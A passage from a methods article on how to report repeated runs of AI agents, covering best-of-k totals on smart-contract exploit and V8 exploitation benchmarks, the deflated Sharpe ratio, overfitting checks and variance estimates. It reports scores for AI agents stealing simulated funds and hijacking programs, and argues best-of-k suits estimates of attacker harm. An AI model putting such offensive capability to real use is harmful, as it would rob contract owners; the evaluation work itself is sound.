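The results on FPC show how sensitive the trend is. Opus 4.5 took 3.1 times as much as GPT-5, which is 1.6 doublings, or about two months of progress at the estimated rate. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to Opus 4.5 searching more thoroughly. That may be right, but comparing each model's best run can't show how often either model does that well.

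### Extra runs help newer models less

Xiao and colleagues also plot the totals, which they call Best@N, for different numbers of runs. Extra runs raise the total less for recent models than for models from a year earlier. The researchers attribute this to newer models finding the best approach more efficiently. If so, a single run of a recent model comes closer to that model's best of eight than a single run of an older model did.

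The chart has a logarithmic scale, though, so the distance between lines represents a ratio. The gap between $1,000 and $5,000 looks larger than the gap between $2 million and $3 million, although the second is a difference of a million dollars.

The lines may also have moved closer together because each contract holds a limited amount of money. Once a model takes nearly all of it in most runs, extra runs can add little to the best result. FPC makes up so much of the total that more consistent results on that contract alone could account for most of the change.

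### The 2026 rerun

In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on an updated version of SCONE-bench, again using Best@8. This version had only 12 contracts, all from thefts reported after January 1, 2026. Claude Mythos Preview took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. The rise from $3.7 million to $35 million doesn't measure progress, because the two sets of contracts held different amounts of money.

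Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts at least once, and Cheng and colleagues say this explains most of its lead. Every other model failed in all eight runs on one contract, Makina.

Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't do a task, since a model that succeeds in 10% of runs has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row. The $35 million total also doesn't show whether Mythos Preview succeeded on Makina once or eight times. Cheng and colleagues report that the newest models exploit flaws more consistently, but a best-of-8 total can't show this.

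Cheng and colleagues estimate that revenue has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. When one contract can be worth millions, a single success in eight runs can noticeably change such an estimate. They have released the dataset and the test software, so other researchers can measure how often each model succeeds.

### One run each on 2,849 contracts

Xiao and colleagues also ran a test that resembles a real search for flaws, giving Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 one run each on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both models found the same two flaws, worth $3,694 in the simulator. Running GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, for a net gain of $218.

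The main benchmark leaves out most of the cost of searching, because every contract in it has a flaw that someone has already exploited. At $1.22 per run, eight runs on each of 20 contracts would cost about $195, which is trivial next to $3.7 million. In the scan, only two of the 2,849 contracts produced any money. Eight runs on each would cost about $27,800, so the seven extra runs would have to bring in about $24,000 more to cover their cost.

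That is unlikely. If $3,694 is GPT-5's true average, the limit given earlier for results that can't fall below zero is eight times that, or about $29,600. To come close to that limit, nearly every run would have to find flaws the others missed. But two models found the same two flaws in one run each, which suggests more runs would mostly find them again.

Xiao and colleagues call their costs a rough upper bound because better filtering would remove many contracts with nothing to find. This would make repeated runs more affordable, but the user would still pay for the runs that found nothing.

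### Why a maximum suits an estimate of possible harm

Best-of-8 reporting makes sense for estimating how much damage an agent could do. An attacker can run the agent repeatedly in a simulator and keep only the most profitable program. Failed runs use computing time but lose no capital. The simulator also measures each program's revenue before the attacker uses it, which is close to the perfect check discussed earlier.

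Lee and Brumley (2026) give a similar reason for reporting the best of three runs in *ExploitBench*, their test of hacking ability. They want to know whether a model can demonstrate a capability at all within a fixed budget, which they call "the capability-ceiling question".

Eight runs may even be too few for estimating possible harm, since a determined attacker could pay for a hundred. But a simulated theft may not be possible in practice, because the amount of money in a contract can change and someone else may take it first. A real attacker used one of the two flaws found in the scan to take about $1,000, four days after the agents discovered it.

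Some attacks allow only one attempt on the real target, so Cheng and colleagues stress that the finished program must work reliably. An unreliable agent might still write such a program in one run out of eight. Lee and Brumley test the program three times under randomized conditions and credit a capability only if all three tests succeed.

A best-of-8 score doesn't measure how reliably an agent finds flaws, which matters to a company that uses the agent to check its own contracts. An agent that finds a flaw in only one run out of eight gets full credit under Best@8, but a single run will miss that flaw 87.5% of the time. The company could therefore place too much trust in a run that finds nothing.

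### The highest tier in three trials

Lee and Brumley test agents on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. They divide progress into 16 capabilities in five tiers, from reaching the faulty code (tier 5) to taking control of the program (tier 1). Each agent gets three runs per flaw, of up to 300 turns each. A turn is one round of thinking and one tool use.

Their main score is more generous than the best single run because it credits an agent with every capability it showed in any of its three runs. If one run shows capabilities A and B and another shows A and C, the agent gets credit for all three, even though no single run showed all three. Capabilities also accumulate within a run, so an agent keeps credit for something it managed once and couldn't repeat.

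Lee and Brumley's public leaderboard ranks agents by the average share of capabilities each agent reaches and lists the highest tier beside it. In some entries, stalled agents get automatic reminders to keep working.

| Agent | Mean capability | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68% | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 with reminders | 34% | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with reminders | 27% | 2 |

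GPT-5.5 has the same highest tier as Mythos Preview, although its mean is less than half as high and it reached tier 1 on only one of the 41 flaws. Reminders raised GPT-5.5's mean, but with them it no longer reached tier 1, so someone who looked only at the highest tier would conclude that the reminders made it worse.

The number of runs also affects the results for Mythos Preview. It achieved the most advanced capability, running code of its own choosing, on 18 flaws in at least one of three runs. Lee and Brumley report that the median success rate on those flaws was two runs out of three, so a single run would succeed on roughly 12. With reminders, the best-of-three count was 16. Cheng and colleagues combined the runs with and without reminders, which gave the model six chances per flaw, and reported 21.

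Lee and Brumley compared models on equal numbers of runs. Anthropic's models had five runs per flaw and the others had three, so they used only runs 1 to 3 for the main results and used the two extra runs to check reliability. Choosing runs by number also prevented anyone from selecting the most successful ones.

Other researchers report results from the same benchmark without selecting the best run. Epoch AI, a research group, charts the mean across runs. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) gives the share of runs that reach tier 2 or higher. Both measures include an agent's failed runs.

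### Dollar totals and capped ratios

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also had agents take money from smart contracts in a simulator, using 200 past thefts. The agent has 30 minutes per case and can test many programs within a run, and the most profitable one determines the score. A user can get this result from a single run, because the agent sees the outcome of each test and can keep its best program.

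Huang and colleagues report the total profit in dollars and an average capped ratio that uses the real attacker's profit as the reference. The table shows five of the ten models they tested.

| Model | Profit ratio | Rank by ratio | Total profit | Rank by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.44 | 1 | $57.4 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 2 | $25.3 million | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 3 | $45.5 million | 2 |
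| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.37 | 5 | $44.7 million | 3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.25 | 6 | $35.0 million | 4 |

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 have almost the same ratio, but Opus 4.7 took 80% more money. GLM-5.1 also took more than GPT-5.4, despite a much lower ratio. One sentence in the article names Opus 4.7 as the leader in profit, but its table puts GPT-5.5 first.

The rankings differ because a few cases are worth far more than the rest. Across the full benchmark of 541 thefts, the median profit was $49,000 and the mean was $2.1 million. The largest theft, $513 million, was almost half of the total. A model can therefore earn more than other models by succeeding on a few valuable contracts, even if it fails on most of the others. The capped ratio gives each contract equal weight, so it is better for comparing skill across many cases.

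### The best run by error

*Market-Bench* (2025) tests whether models can write programs that simulate trading strategies. It scores each program by how far its output is from that of a correct reference program, so lower is better and a profitable strategy earns no extra credit. The leaderboard, AfterQuery's *Introductory Quantitative Trading*, lists the mean error and the best run's error for 13 models on three strategies.

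| Strategy | Model | Mean error | Rank by mean | Best run's error | Rank by best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled trades | Gemini 3 Pro | 14.83 | 1 | 14.83 | 5 |
| Scheduled trades | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 844.74 | 9 | 0.002 | 1 |
| Pairs trading | Qwen3 Max | 408,991,460.86 | 13 | 100.14 | 6 |
| Hedging | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16,157.31 | 6 | 805.16 | 1 |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max wrote an almost perfect program for scheduled trades at least once, but its other attempts were often much worse. Gemini 3 Pro's best run had the same error as its average, so a user would know what to expect. Qwen3 Max's mean error on pairs trading is so high that at least one run must have had an error of 409 million or more, which a reader couldn't tell from its best run.

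A user couldn't reliably identify the best run here, because measuring the errors requires the correct output. A user who already had a program that produced that output wouldn't need another. The mean is more relevant to someone who must use the first program a model writes, although one enormous error can dominate it.

### Earlier benchmarks

Several older benchmarks also reported best-of-k results. For MLE-bench, released in 2024, OpenAI had agents enter 75 past data-science competitions from Kaggle. The model o1-preview did well enough for a medal in 16.9% of the competitions with one attempt, and in 34.1% with eight attempts (its pass@8 score). Models have improved greatly since then, and the benchmark's public leaderboard now reports averages over repeated runs.

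RE-Bench, also from 2024, fixed the total time, so making more attempts left less time for each. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, used it to compare agents with human experts on seven machine-learning research tasks. An agent with eight hours could make one long attempt, or make 16 half-hour attempts and keep the best. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when each had two hours in total, but the experts scored about twice as high as the agents when each had 32 hours. These results no longer describe current models, but METR later included the tasks in its estimates of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.

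SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in 2025, measured agents' earnings on 1,488 software jobs from Upwork, worth $1 million in total. Its main results allowed one attempt per job rather than taking the best of several, and an agent earned either the full price of a job or nothing. Total earnings were therefore pass@1 weighted by price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned about $400,000, but newer models solve far more of these jobs.

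## Correcting a trading result for the number of strategies tried

Readers of SCONE-bench know that each total comes from the best of eight runs on every contract. An agent that searches for a trading strategy also picks a best result, but it does so within a single run, and often nobody records how many results it chose from. It writes a strategy, tests it on past prices (a backtest), then revises and retests it. If it runs 100 tests and reports the strategy with the highest profit, the testers see only the best of 100 results.

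This problem is older than LLM agents. In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, Bailey and López de Prado (2014) point out that software can backtest millions of strategies, and people who ignore the number of trials will expect too much of the best one. Their correction compares the best backtest result with the best that the same number of unskilled strategies would produce.

### How well the best unskilled strategy would do

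The correction uses the Sharpe ratio, which is the average excess return divided by the standard deviation of those returns. Doubling every stake doubles both, so an agent can't raise its Sharpe ratio just by betting more.

A strategy without skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but it can look good by chance over a limited period. The best of N such strategies will, on average, have this Sharpe ratio:

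SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

- N is the trial count.
- V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials.
- Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.
- γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, and e is about 2.718.

The part in square brackets approximates the expected maximum of N normal results, listed as m_k in the earlier table. It gives 1.57 for ten strategies (the exact value is 1.54), 2.53 for 100 and 3.26 for 1,000. With only one strategy there is nothing to choose from, so the threshold is zero.

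If the trials differ only by chance, the threshold for an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly the term in brackets divided by the square root of the number of years. The best of 100 unskilled strategies would have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 after one year and 0.8 after ten.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) measures how convincingly the winner beats this threshold:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 × SR²)]

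SR is the winner's observed Sharpe ratio and T is the number of returns in its record. Both Sharpe ratios must use the same time unit as the returns, so daily returns need daily ratios. γ₃ is the skewness, which is negative when the extreme results are mostly losses. γ₄ is the kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme results are more common. For a strategy with a positive Sharpe ratio, frequent extremes and large losses widen the margin of error. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers usually require at least 0.95.

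The DSR is one minus a p-value, as the documentation of SharpeBench, a software package for scoring trading agents, correctly says. A DSR of 0.95 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equaled the threshold would have had a 95% chance of producing a lower ratio than the one observed. *Backtesting and Validation*, a course text, misinterprets the DSR as a "selection-adjusted probability of genuine skill". That probability also depends on how common skilled strategies are, which the formula leaves out.

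The 0.95 threshold is also stricter than an ordinary 5% test, because the best strategy must beat the expected best result by 1.64 standard errors. If 100 independent strategies have no skill and normally distributed returns, the best one passes in only about 0.15% of searches.

Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, propose another correction, which reduces the reported Sharpe ratio itself. They call the reduction a "haircut".

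### 545 trials and 139 days

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models that read company news could predict the prices of large US stocks. The researchers wrote their trading rules in advance, chose among models and settings using data from 2025, and tested the final strategies once on January to July 2026. They also logged every trial, including every filter, model and trading rule they compared.

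The log held 545 trials when Dehkordi and colleagues evaluated the strategies, and the test covered 139 days of returns. They could not measure the variance of the trials' Sharpe ratios because most trials had produced other kinds of scores, so they used the variance expected from sampling error, (1 + SR²/2)/(T − 1). Its square root is about 0.085 here, and the bracket for 545 trials is 3.08, so the threshold is a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26. Multiplying by √252, for the trading days in a year, gives an annual threshold of about 4.1.

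After trading costs, every main portfolio lost money except one, which held one stock long and one short on a few days. It had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.50 and a DSR of 0.024, the highest of any portfolio. The table shows how the DSR would change with the reported number of trials. The row for 545 trials matches the published result, and the other rows assume normally distributed returns.

| Reported trial count | Threshold per day | DSR |
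|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 545 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 1,620 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

A report that omitted the other trials could give this portfolio a DSR of 0.87. The first few trials matter most, because going from one trial to ten raises the threshold far more than going from 545 to 1,620. The portfolio would fail at any count in the table, so whether all 545 entries should count as strategies makes little difference here.

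The log later grew to 1,620 because Dehkordi and colleagues kept exploring after the main test. They tried 75 combinations of model and condition, looking for ones that might predict prices after the market opened. Eight did well in both halves of the 2025 selection data, and strategies based on them had Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 before costs. On the 2026 data, five of the eight predictions changed direction and every strategy lost money after costs. The 6.8 came from a quarter with only 59 usable trading days. Over that period, the best of 75 independent, unskilled strategies would be expected to have a Sharpe ratio of about 5.

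### Splitting the record into blocks

The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) measures how well the selection itself works. It is the chance that the strategy with the best results on one part of the data will rank in the bottom half on the rest. Testers estimate it by repeating the selection many times:

1. They take the returns of every strategy tried over the same period and cut the period into blocks, usually 16.
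2. They choose eight blocks for selection and keep the other eight for testing. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
3. For each one, they find the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio in the selection blocks and its rank among all strategies in the test blocks.
4. The PBO is the share of splits in which that strategy ranks at or below the median.

If all the strategies are noise, the PBO should be about 50% on average. If one is much better than the others, it will usually perform best in both halves, so the PBO will be close to zero. *Backtesting and Validation* credits the method's inventors with a rule that rejects any search with a PBO above 5%.

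The calculation also needs the returns of the discarded strategies, so it can't be done if the agent saved only its best one. It compares the strategies only with one another, so a winner can keep its rank in every split while its profits disappear, as long as the other strategies do even worse.

### Searches with a complete log

In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) built a system that logs every strategy an agent tests. The agent can't write its own code. It assembles strategies from approved parts, and a single program backtests them all, so the log is complete. The agent searched on one period, and Gencay then tested its best strategy on a later, unseen period with realistic trading costs.

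The searches used two sets of assets. For 453 large US stocks, the search period was 2017 to 2021 and the later period was 2022 to 2025. For 39 exchange-traded funds covering stocks, bonds, commodities and currencies, the periods were 2007 to 2016 and 2017 to 2025. Most searches used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and one used the newer Claude Sonnet 5.

| Search | Trial count | Sharpe ratio in search | Sharpe ratio later | DSR | PBO |
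|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, stocks | 102 | 1.69 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, stocks | at least 80 | 0.44 | −0.33 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1, stocks, five repeats | 18 each | – | 0.59 to 0.70 | 0.15 to 0.29 | – |
| GPT-4.1, funds | 20 | 0.37 | −0.23 | – | 0.80 |

The first two searches each had a budget of 100 candidates, of which 99 and 80 were valid. GPT-4.1's best strategy traded against recent price moves and also used trading volume. Its Sharpe ratio of 1.69 was well above the 1.15 from simply holding all the stocks, but it did not exceed the 1.21 threshold for 102 trials by enough to bring the DSR to 0.95. Over the four years of the later period, the strategy gained 4.7%, while holding the stocks gained 40.8%. The PBO was only 0.01 despite this weak result, because the strategy still ranked high among mostly losing candidates.

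For the funds, the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) was more useful. It was 0.80 before Gencay looked at the later period, in which the chosen strategy lost 21%.

The five repeated runs are harder to interpret. All five settled on the same type of strategy, which buys or sells when price swings widen, and gained between 26% and 33% in the later period. None came close to a DSR of 0.95. They also earned less than the 40.8% from holding the stocks, so their profits may have come more from a rising market than from the agent. Even a strategy with random weights made 23% on the funds over nine years.

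Gencay rejected every strategy the models found, but that doesn't prove they were all worthless. The evidence for a Sharpe ratio grows only with the square root of time, so it takes about 11 years of new data to clearly distinguish a true ratio of 0.6 from zero. Gencay's tests also failed to confirm a well-known strategy that follows price trends, although it gained 55% over the nine later years. The tests did confirm that holding the funds, or a US stock index, was profitable.

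A complete log can still miss earlier choices. Gencay also tested his own trading system on gold and counted it as a single trial, because he had fixed its rules before the test. It made 34% from 2007 to 2016, then lost 13% from 2017 to 2025 while gold gained 257%. He developed the system during the first period, so the count would leave out any versions he tried and dropped. LLMs have a similar advantage if they learned from their training data which strategies worked in those years.

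### A strategy that knew the next day's prices

Gencay also planted a strategy that used the next day's returns, which no real trader could know. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the search period and 51.5 in the later one, and its DSR was 1.00. Gencay reports that it also passed the PBO test, but the results include no PBO figure for it.

The corrections fail here because they adjust only for luck, and this strategy's result came from future data. It used that data in both periods, so testing it on later data didn't reveal the problem either. Gencay's remedy is to make future data inaccessible to the agent instead of telling the agent not to use it. Bencsik and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem in agents that tested on near copies of their training data.

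An LLM's training data may also include the outcomes it is tested on. Dehkordi and colleagues removed company names from the news, but commercial models still identified the right company out of four in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with 28% for guesses based only on how much news each company had. The models were released after the test period, so their training data may have covered how events turned out. Recognizing a company doesn't mean remembering its share price, and the models' poor results suggest that any such memory helped little. Dehkordi and colleagues plan a cleaner test on news published after the models' release.

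### How two benchmarks handle the problem

SharpeBench, from the company General Liquidity, combines deflation with pass^k. It ranks an agent only if the agent's returns survive a correction for the number of agents tested, it meets the standard in every run and market period, and its record of decisions passes a separate check. SharpeBench also reports raw returns but never ranks agents by them. Toca (2026) explains in *Introducing SharpeBench* that the benchmark adds pass^k because a single corrected figure can hide an agent that does well in most runs and disastrously in the rest.

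Because pass^k falls as k grows, rankings are comparable only if every agent has the same number of runs.

The deflation adjusts for the number of agents, but each agent may have tried many strategies before its developer submitted it. In the version for testing one's own strategies, users enter the trial count themselves, and the software cannot check it.

The spread of the trials' Sharpe ratios matters as much as their number. If users don't supply it, the current software assumes an annual standard deviation of 0.5, which puts the threshold for 200 trials at about 1.4. Up to version 0.19.0, some functions treated 0.5 as a daily figure instead of an annual one, which raised the annual threshold to about 22, too high for any legitimate strategy to reach.

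*Report2Alpha-Bench* (Zhang, Yang and Meng, 2026) cites the deflated Sharpe ratio but doesn't calculate it. Its agents read a broker's research report and spend seven rounds developing formulas that rank Chinese stocks, using data from 2022 and 2023. A fixed rule then selects formulas that have a Sharpe ratio of at least 3 and aren't too similar to one another. The benchmark scores the selected group on data from 2024 and 2025, and the group earns no points unless its Sharpe ratio reaches 2.

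The higher bar for selection is a rough substitute for deflation. The 28 runs produced 3,897 candidates, or about 139 per run. By the formula above, the best of 139 independent, unskilled candidates would reach about 2 over the selection period, and the best of 700, the most a run may propose, would reach about 2.4. A bar of 3 therefore excludes most lucky finds, although it doesn't rise for agents that test more candidates.

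Nineteen of the 28 groups passed on the later data. Results from the selection period said almost nothing about which model was better:

| Model | Average Sharpe ratio of selected formulas, 2022–2023 | Sharpe ratio of the group, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.86 | 4.48 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 3.74 | 4.28 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.86 | 2.87 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 3.68 | 2.30 |

The second column leaves out three runs in which no formula qualified. Combining several different formulas raises the Sharpe ratio, which is how the first two models could do better on new data than in the search. The later data may not have been entirely new, since the models could have seen it in training. Each model attempted each report only once, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much results vary between runs.

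### What applies to repeated runs of one agent

If testers publish every run, the mean needs no correction and is the best estimate of what the same agent will earn next time. Deflation is useful when a run produces something the user will keep, such as a finished strategy, because the user then cares about how that strategy will perform rather than the agent's average.

When only the best of several runs is reported, the trial count must include every strategy tried within each run. Gencay's five repeated searches had 18 trials each. Someone who published only the best strategy from all five would have chosen from 90, which makes the threshold about a third higher than for 18. Counting only the five runs as trials would set the threshold at less than half the correct level.

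Counting trials is harder when strategies are similar, because a hundred near copies of one strategy offer far fewer chances of a lucky result than a hundred unrelated ones. Wikipedia's draft article *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* therefore defines N as the number of "effectively independent trials". The choice of N could have changed Gencay's main verdict. The 99 valid strategies from GPT-4.1 used only 22 different combinations of data features. With N = 22 and the same variance, the DSR would be about 0.96 instead of 0.86, just enough to pass. The right count is probably in between, because strategies with the same features could still use them differently. The later results were poor whichever count is used.

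Repeated runs can be just as similar. Three of the five repeated searches produced nearly identical strategies, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than five independent discoveries would be.

With few runs, the variance V is also uncertain. If testers estimate a standard deviation from five normally distributed results, the true value could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and the threshold is uncertain by the same factor.

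Many agent benchmarks don't produce a series of returns. A simulated shop, for example, ends with one final balance, which is not enough to calculate a Sharpe ratio. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) applies the deflated Sharpe ratio to individual stock purchases instead of days, although purchases that overlap in time aren't independent.

A comparison with random choices works for any kind of score. For each of their strategies, Dehkordi and colleagues built 100 portfolios from random signals, using the same news events. The strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio before costs, 1.88, beat only 93 of its 100 random counterparts. Testers of a shop or trading agent could run a random-decision program k times per task and compare its best-of-k total with the agent's.

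For SCONE-bench, the comparison would be trivial, because random programs would almost never take money from a contract. Stealing $3.5 million in the simulator is therefore clear evidence of skill, even if it took eight attempts.

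## What to report beside a best-of-k figure

Testers who report the best of k runs already have the results of the other runs, so they can publish the average, the spread and the losses with almost no extra work. Users need several of these figures because an agent can have a high average profit and still lose money in most runs.

### A measure for each question

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How much will the agent earn on average? | Mean profit |
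| How much does a typical run earn? | Median profit |
| How much do results vary from run to run? | Standard deviation across runs of the same task |
| How often does the agent lose money? | Share of losing runs |
| How bad are the bad runs? | min@k, or the average of the worst runs |
| How often does the agent earn enough every time? | pass^k at a stated profit threshold |
| How much could a user gain by picking the best run? | best@k for every k, starting at 1 |

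The mean matters most to someone who will run the agent many times, because gains and losses then add up. Someone who will run it once may care more about the median. Task A in the earlier example has a mean of $25 but a median of $5, because one run earned $150.

min@k falls as k grows, so it can only compare agents at the same k. The average of the worst fifth of runs doesn't have this problem. Finance researchers call it conditional value at risk. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, used it to test eight models on collecting records from a simulated data service that produced errors and duplicates. GPT-4o had the fifth-highest mean but scored zero in its worst run, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787 out of 1. With only five runs, the worst fifth is a single run, so this measure is useful mainly when testers have 20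 or more.

A trading agent can also lose heavily in the middle of a run and recover by the end. Maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, measures such losses.

Testers should choose the profit threshold for pass^k before they see the results. In the three-task example, pass^2 is 47% if any profit counts as a success but 17% if the agent must earn at least $10. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends fixing minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. It also keeps the measures separate instead of combining them into one score, where a high average could hide frequent failures.

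### Three tasks reported in full

The table below reports the three tasks more fully, with five runs per task and amounts in dollars. The last column describes one pass through all three tasks, assuming luck on one task is unrelated to luck on the others.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25 | 10 | −8 | 27 |
| Standard error of the mean | 32.8 | 0.7 | 15.3 | 36.2 |
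| Median | 5 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Standard deviation across runs | 73.3 | 1.6 | 34.2 | 80.9 |
| Share with a loss | 40% | 0% | 40% | 39% |
| Lowest of five | −40 | 8 | −60 | −92 |
| Highest of five | 150 | 12 | 30 | 192 |

The last two totals are the sum of the tasks' lowest results and the sum of their highest results. The median and the share of losses for all three tasks come from the 125 possible combinations of one run from each task, 49 of which lose money.

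The standard error estimates how far the observed mean is likely to be from the agent's true mean. For a total over several tasks, where task i has nᵢ runs with a standard deviation of sᵢ:

standard error of the total = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ + …)

Here it is √(73.3²/5 + 1.6²/5 + 34.2²/5), or about $36. The standard error of an average over M tasks is this result divided by M. *RecurSciBench* (2026) uses the version for averages to test whether research agents can improve themselves. One agent's average score rose from 0.5053 to 0.5090 after it evolved. The standard errors were 0.0058 and 0.0035, so the improvement was about half the standard error of the difference and could easily be due to chance.

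The formula assumes that luck is independent between tasks. If all the tasks in a pass share the same market month, testers should add up the profit for each pass and use the standard deviation of those totals.

With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval for the agent's true mean total is about −$63 to $117. The interval is only approximate, because task A's profits are far from normally distributed. Without the $150 run, the mean total would be −$4.

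The full results don't show whether the agent does better than doing nothing, which earns $0, but someone who sees only the $192 would conclude that it is very profitable. Only task B is reliably profitable, and it contributes about $10. If each run costs $5, the mean for one pass falls from $27 to $12.

The totals for smaller values of k show how much of the $192 depends on being able to choose:

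| k | Total of best@k | Total of min@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $27 | $27 |
| 2 | $90 | −$36 |
| 3 | $129 | −$60 |
| 4 | $162 | −$78 |
| 5 | $192 | −$92 |

### Why the spread between tasks is not enough

A standard deviation across tasks measures how much the tasks differ from one another. The three task means of $25, $10 and −$8 have a standard deviation of $16.50. An agent that earned those amounts on every run would have the same standard deviation, even though a user could predict its profit exactly.

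Mixing variation between tasks with variation between runs of the same task can also make an agent look less consistent than it is. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent failed every time on 83 tasks and succeeded every time on ten, so only 35 had mixed results. The standard deviation of the overall score was 1.75 percentage points under a formula that gave every run the same 19.5% chance of success, but 1.01 points when calculated only from the variation within tasks.

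Differences between tasks do matter if testers want to predict how the agent will do on other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. For M tasks with n runs each:

variance of the average score = (variance between tasks + average run-to-run variance / n) / M

The variance between tasks is the variance of the agent's true mean profit from task to task. Suppose the standard deviation is $100 both for these means and for the runs within each task. The table gives the standard error of the average profit, both for describing the agent on these tasks and for predicting its average on similar ones.

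| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error for these tasks | Standard error for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | $22 | $32 |
| 20 | 10 | $7 | $23 |
| 20 | Unlimited | $0 | $22 |
| 40 | 1 | $16 | $22 |

Running 40 tasks once each predicts performance on similar tasks as well as running 20 tasks an unlimited number of times. But with only one run per task, testers can't separate run-to-run variance from differences between tasks, so they still need to repeat at least some tasks.

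Milletarì and Kundu focus on pass-or-fail tasks but note that the split also works for other scores with a finite variance. The split assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work of interest. If testers picked unusual tasks, more runs won't correct that.

### Resampling tasks and runs

Testers can also estimate uncertainty by resampling their own results, a method called the bootstrap. A version with two levels works like this:

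1. Draw tasks at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the benchmark.
2. For each task drawn, draw runs with replacement from that task's runs, as many as the agent made.
3. Calculate the average profit.
4. Repeat this about 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

To draw a conclusion about only these particular tasks, testers should skip the first step and keep every task. With few runs, the resulting range is too narrow, by about 18% with three runs per task and 11% with five.

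Resampling only the tasks may be enough for a conclusion about similar tasks. Each task's average already includes some luck from its runs, so resampling the runs as well counts part of that luck twice and makes the range too wide. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), which measures how much written instructions help agents, resamples only the tasks. It uses three runs per task and describes that as too few for a reliable standard error across runs.

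The order of the steps also matters. *GraSP* (2026) first draws three runs from the three available, then draws a new set of tasks for each. This accounts for luck shared by a whole run. But drawing different tasks for each run lets differences between tasks partly cancel out, so the range can be too narrow for predicting results on other tasks.

As explained earlier, drawing with replacement underestimates a maximum, so these methods work better for means.

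### Comparing agents on the same tasks

To compare two agents, testers should run both on the same tasks and market periods and analyze the difference in average profit for each task and period. Taking the difference cancels out anything that affects both agents equally.

In an earlier example, the market contributed a standard deviation of 6 points to monthly returns, and run-to-run luck contributed 3. If two such agents each trade once in different months, the difference between their returns has a standard deviation of 9.5 points. If they trade in the same month and the market affects them equally, the standard deviation is 4.2 points. Testers would need about five times as many comparisons across different months to get the same precision. Comparing agents in the same month helps less when they react differently to the market, and it can increase the variance of the difference if one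 bets on rising prices and the other on falling prices.

*GraSP* and *SkillBuffBench* keep this pairing when they resample by using the same drawn tasks for every agent or condition. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses two simpler paired tests. McNemar's test compares the number of tasks that changed from consistently solved to not consistently solved with the number that changed the other way. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the number of successful runs on each task, so it can detect an improvement from one success in five runs to three.

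The Wilcoxon test also works for average profits. It ranks the differences by size, so a task with a million-dollar difference counts only slightly more than the task ranked just below it. So it can test whether one agent usually does better, but not whether it earns more in total.

### How much of the variance comes from the agent

When several agents attempt the same task repeatedly, testers can split the variance in their results. The spread within agents is the square root of their average run-to-run variance. The spread between agents is the standard deviation of their means. The share of variance explained by the choice of agent, called eta squared, is:

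Σ nₘ(x̄ₘ − x̄)² / Σ (x − x̄)²

In the top line, nₘ is the number of runs by agent m, x̄ₘ is that agent's mean and x̄ is the mean of all runs. The bottom line adds up the squared distance of every run from the overall mean.

Luck alone makes this share greater than zero. If M identical agents make N runs in total, the share averages (M − 1)/(N − 1), which is 20% for two agents with three runs each.

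Luck also creates a spread between agents. With n runs per agent, this spread is about the spread within agents divided by √n. For the most specified prompt in the tests by Bencsik and colleagues, luck would produce a spread between agents of 0.019/√5, or 0.0085. The observed spread was 0.009.

The share also depends on which agents the testers include. Adding an agent that always fails raises the share, even though the other agents become no more consistent.

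### Choosing the number of runs

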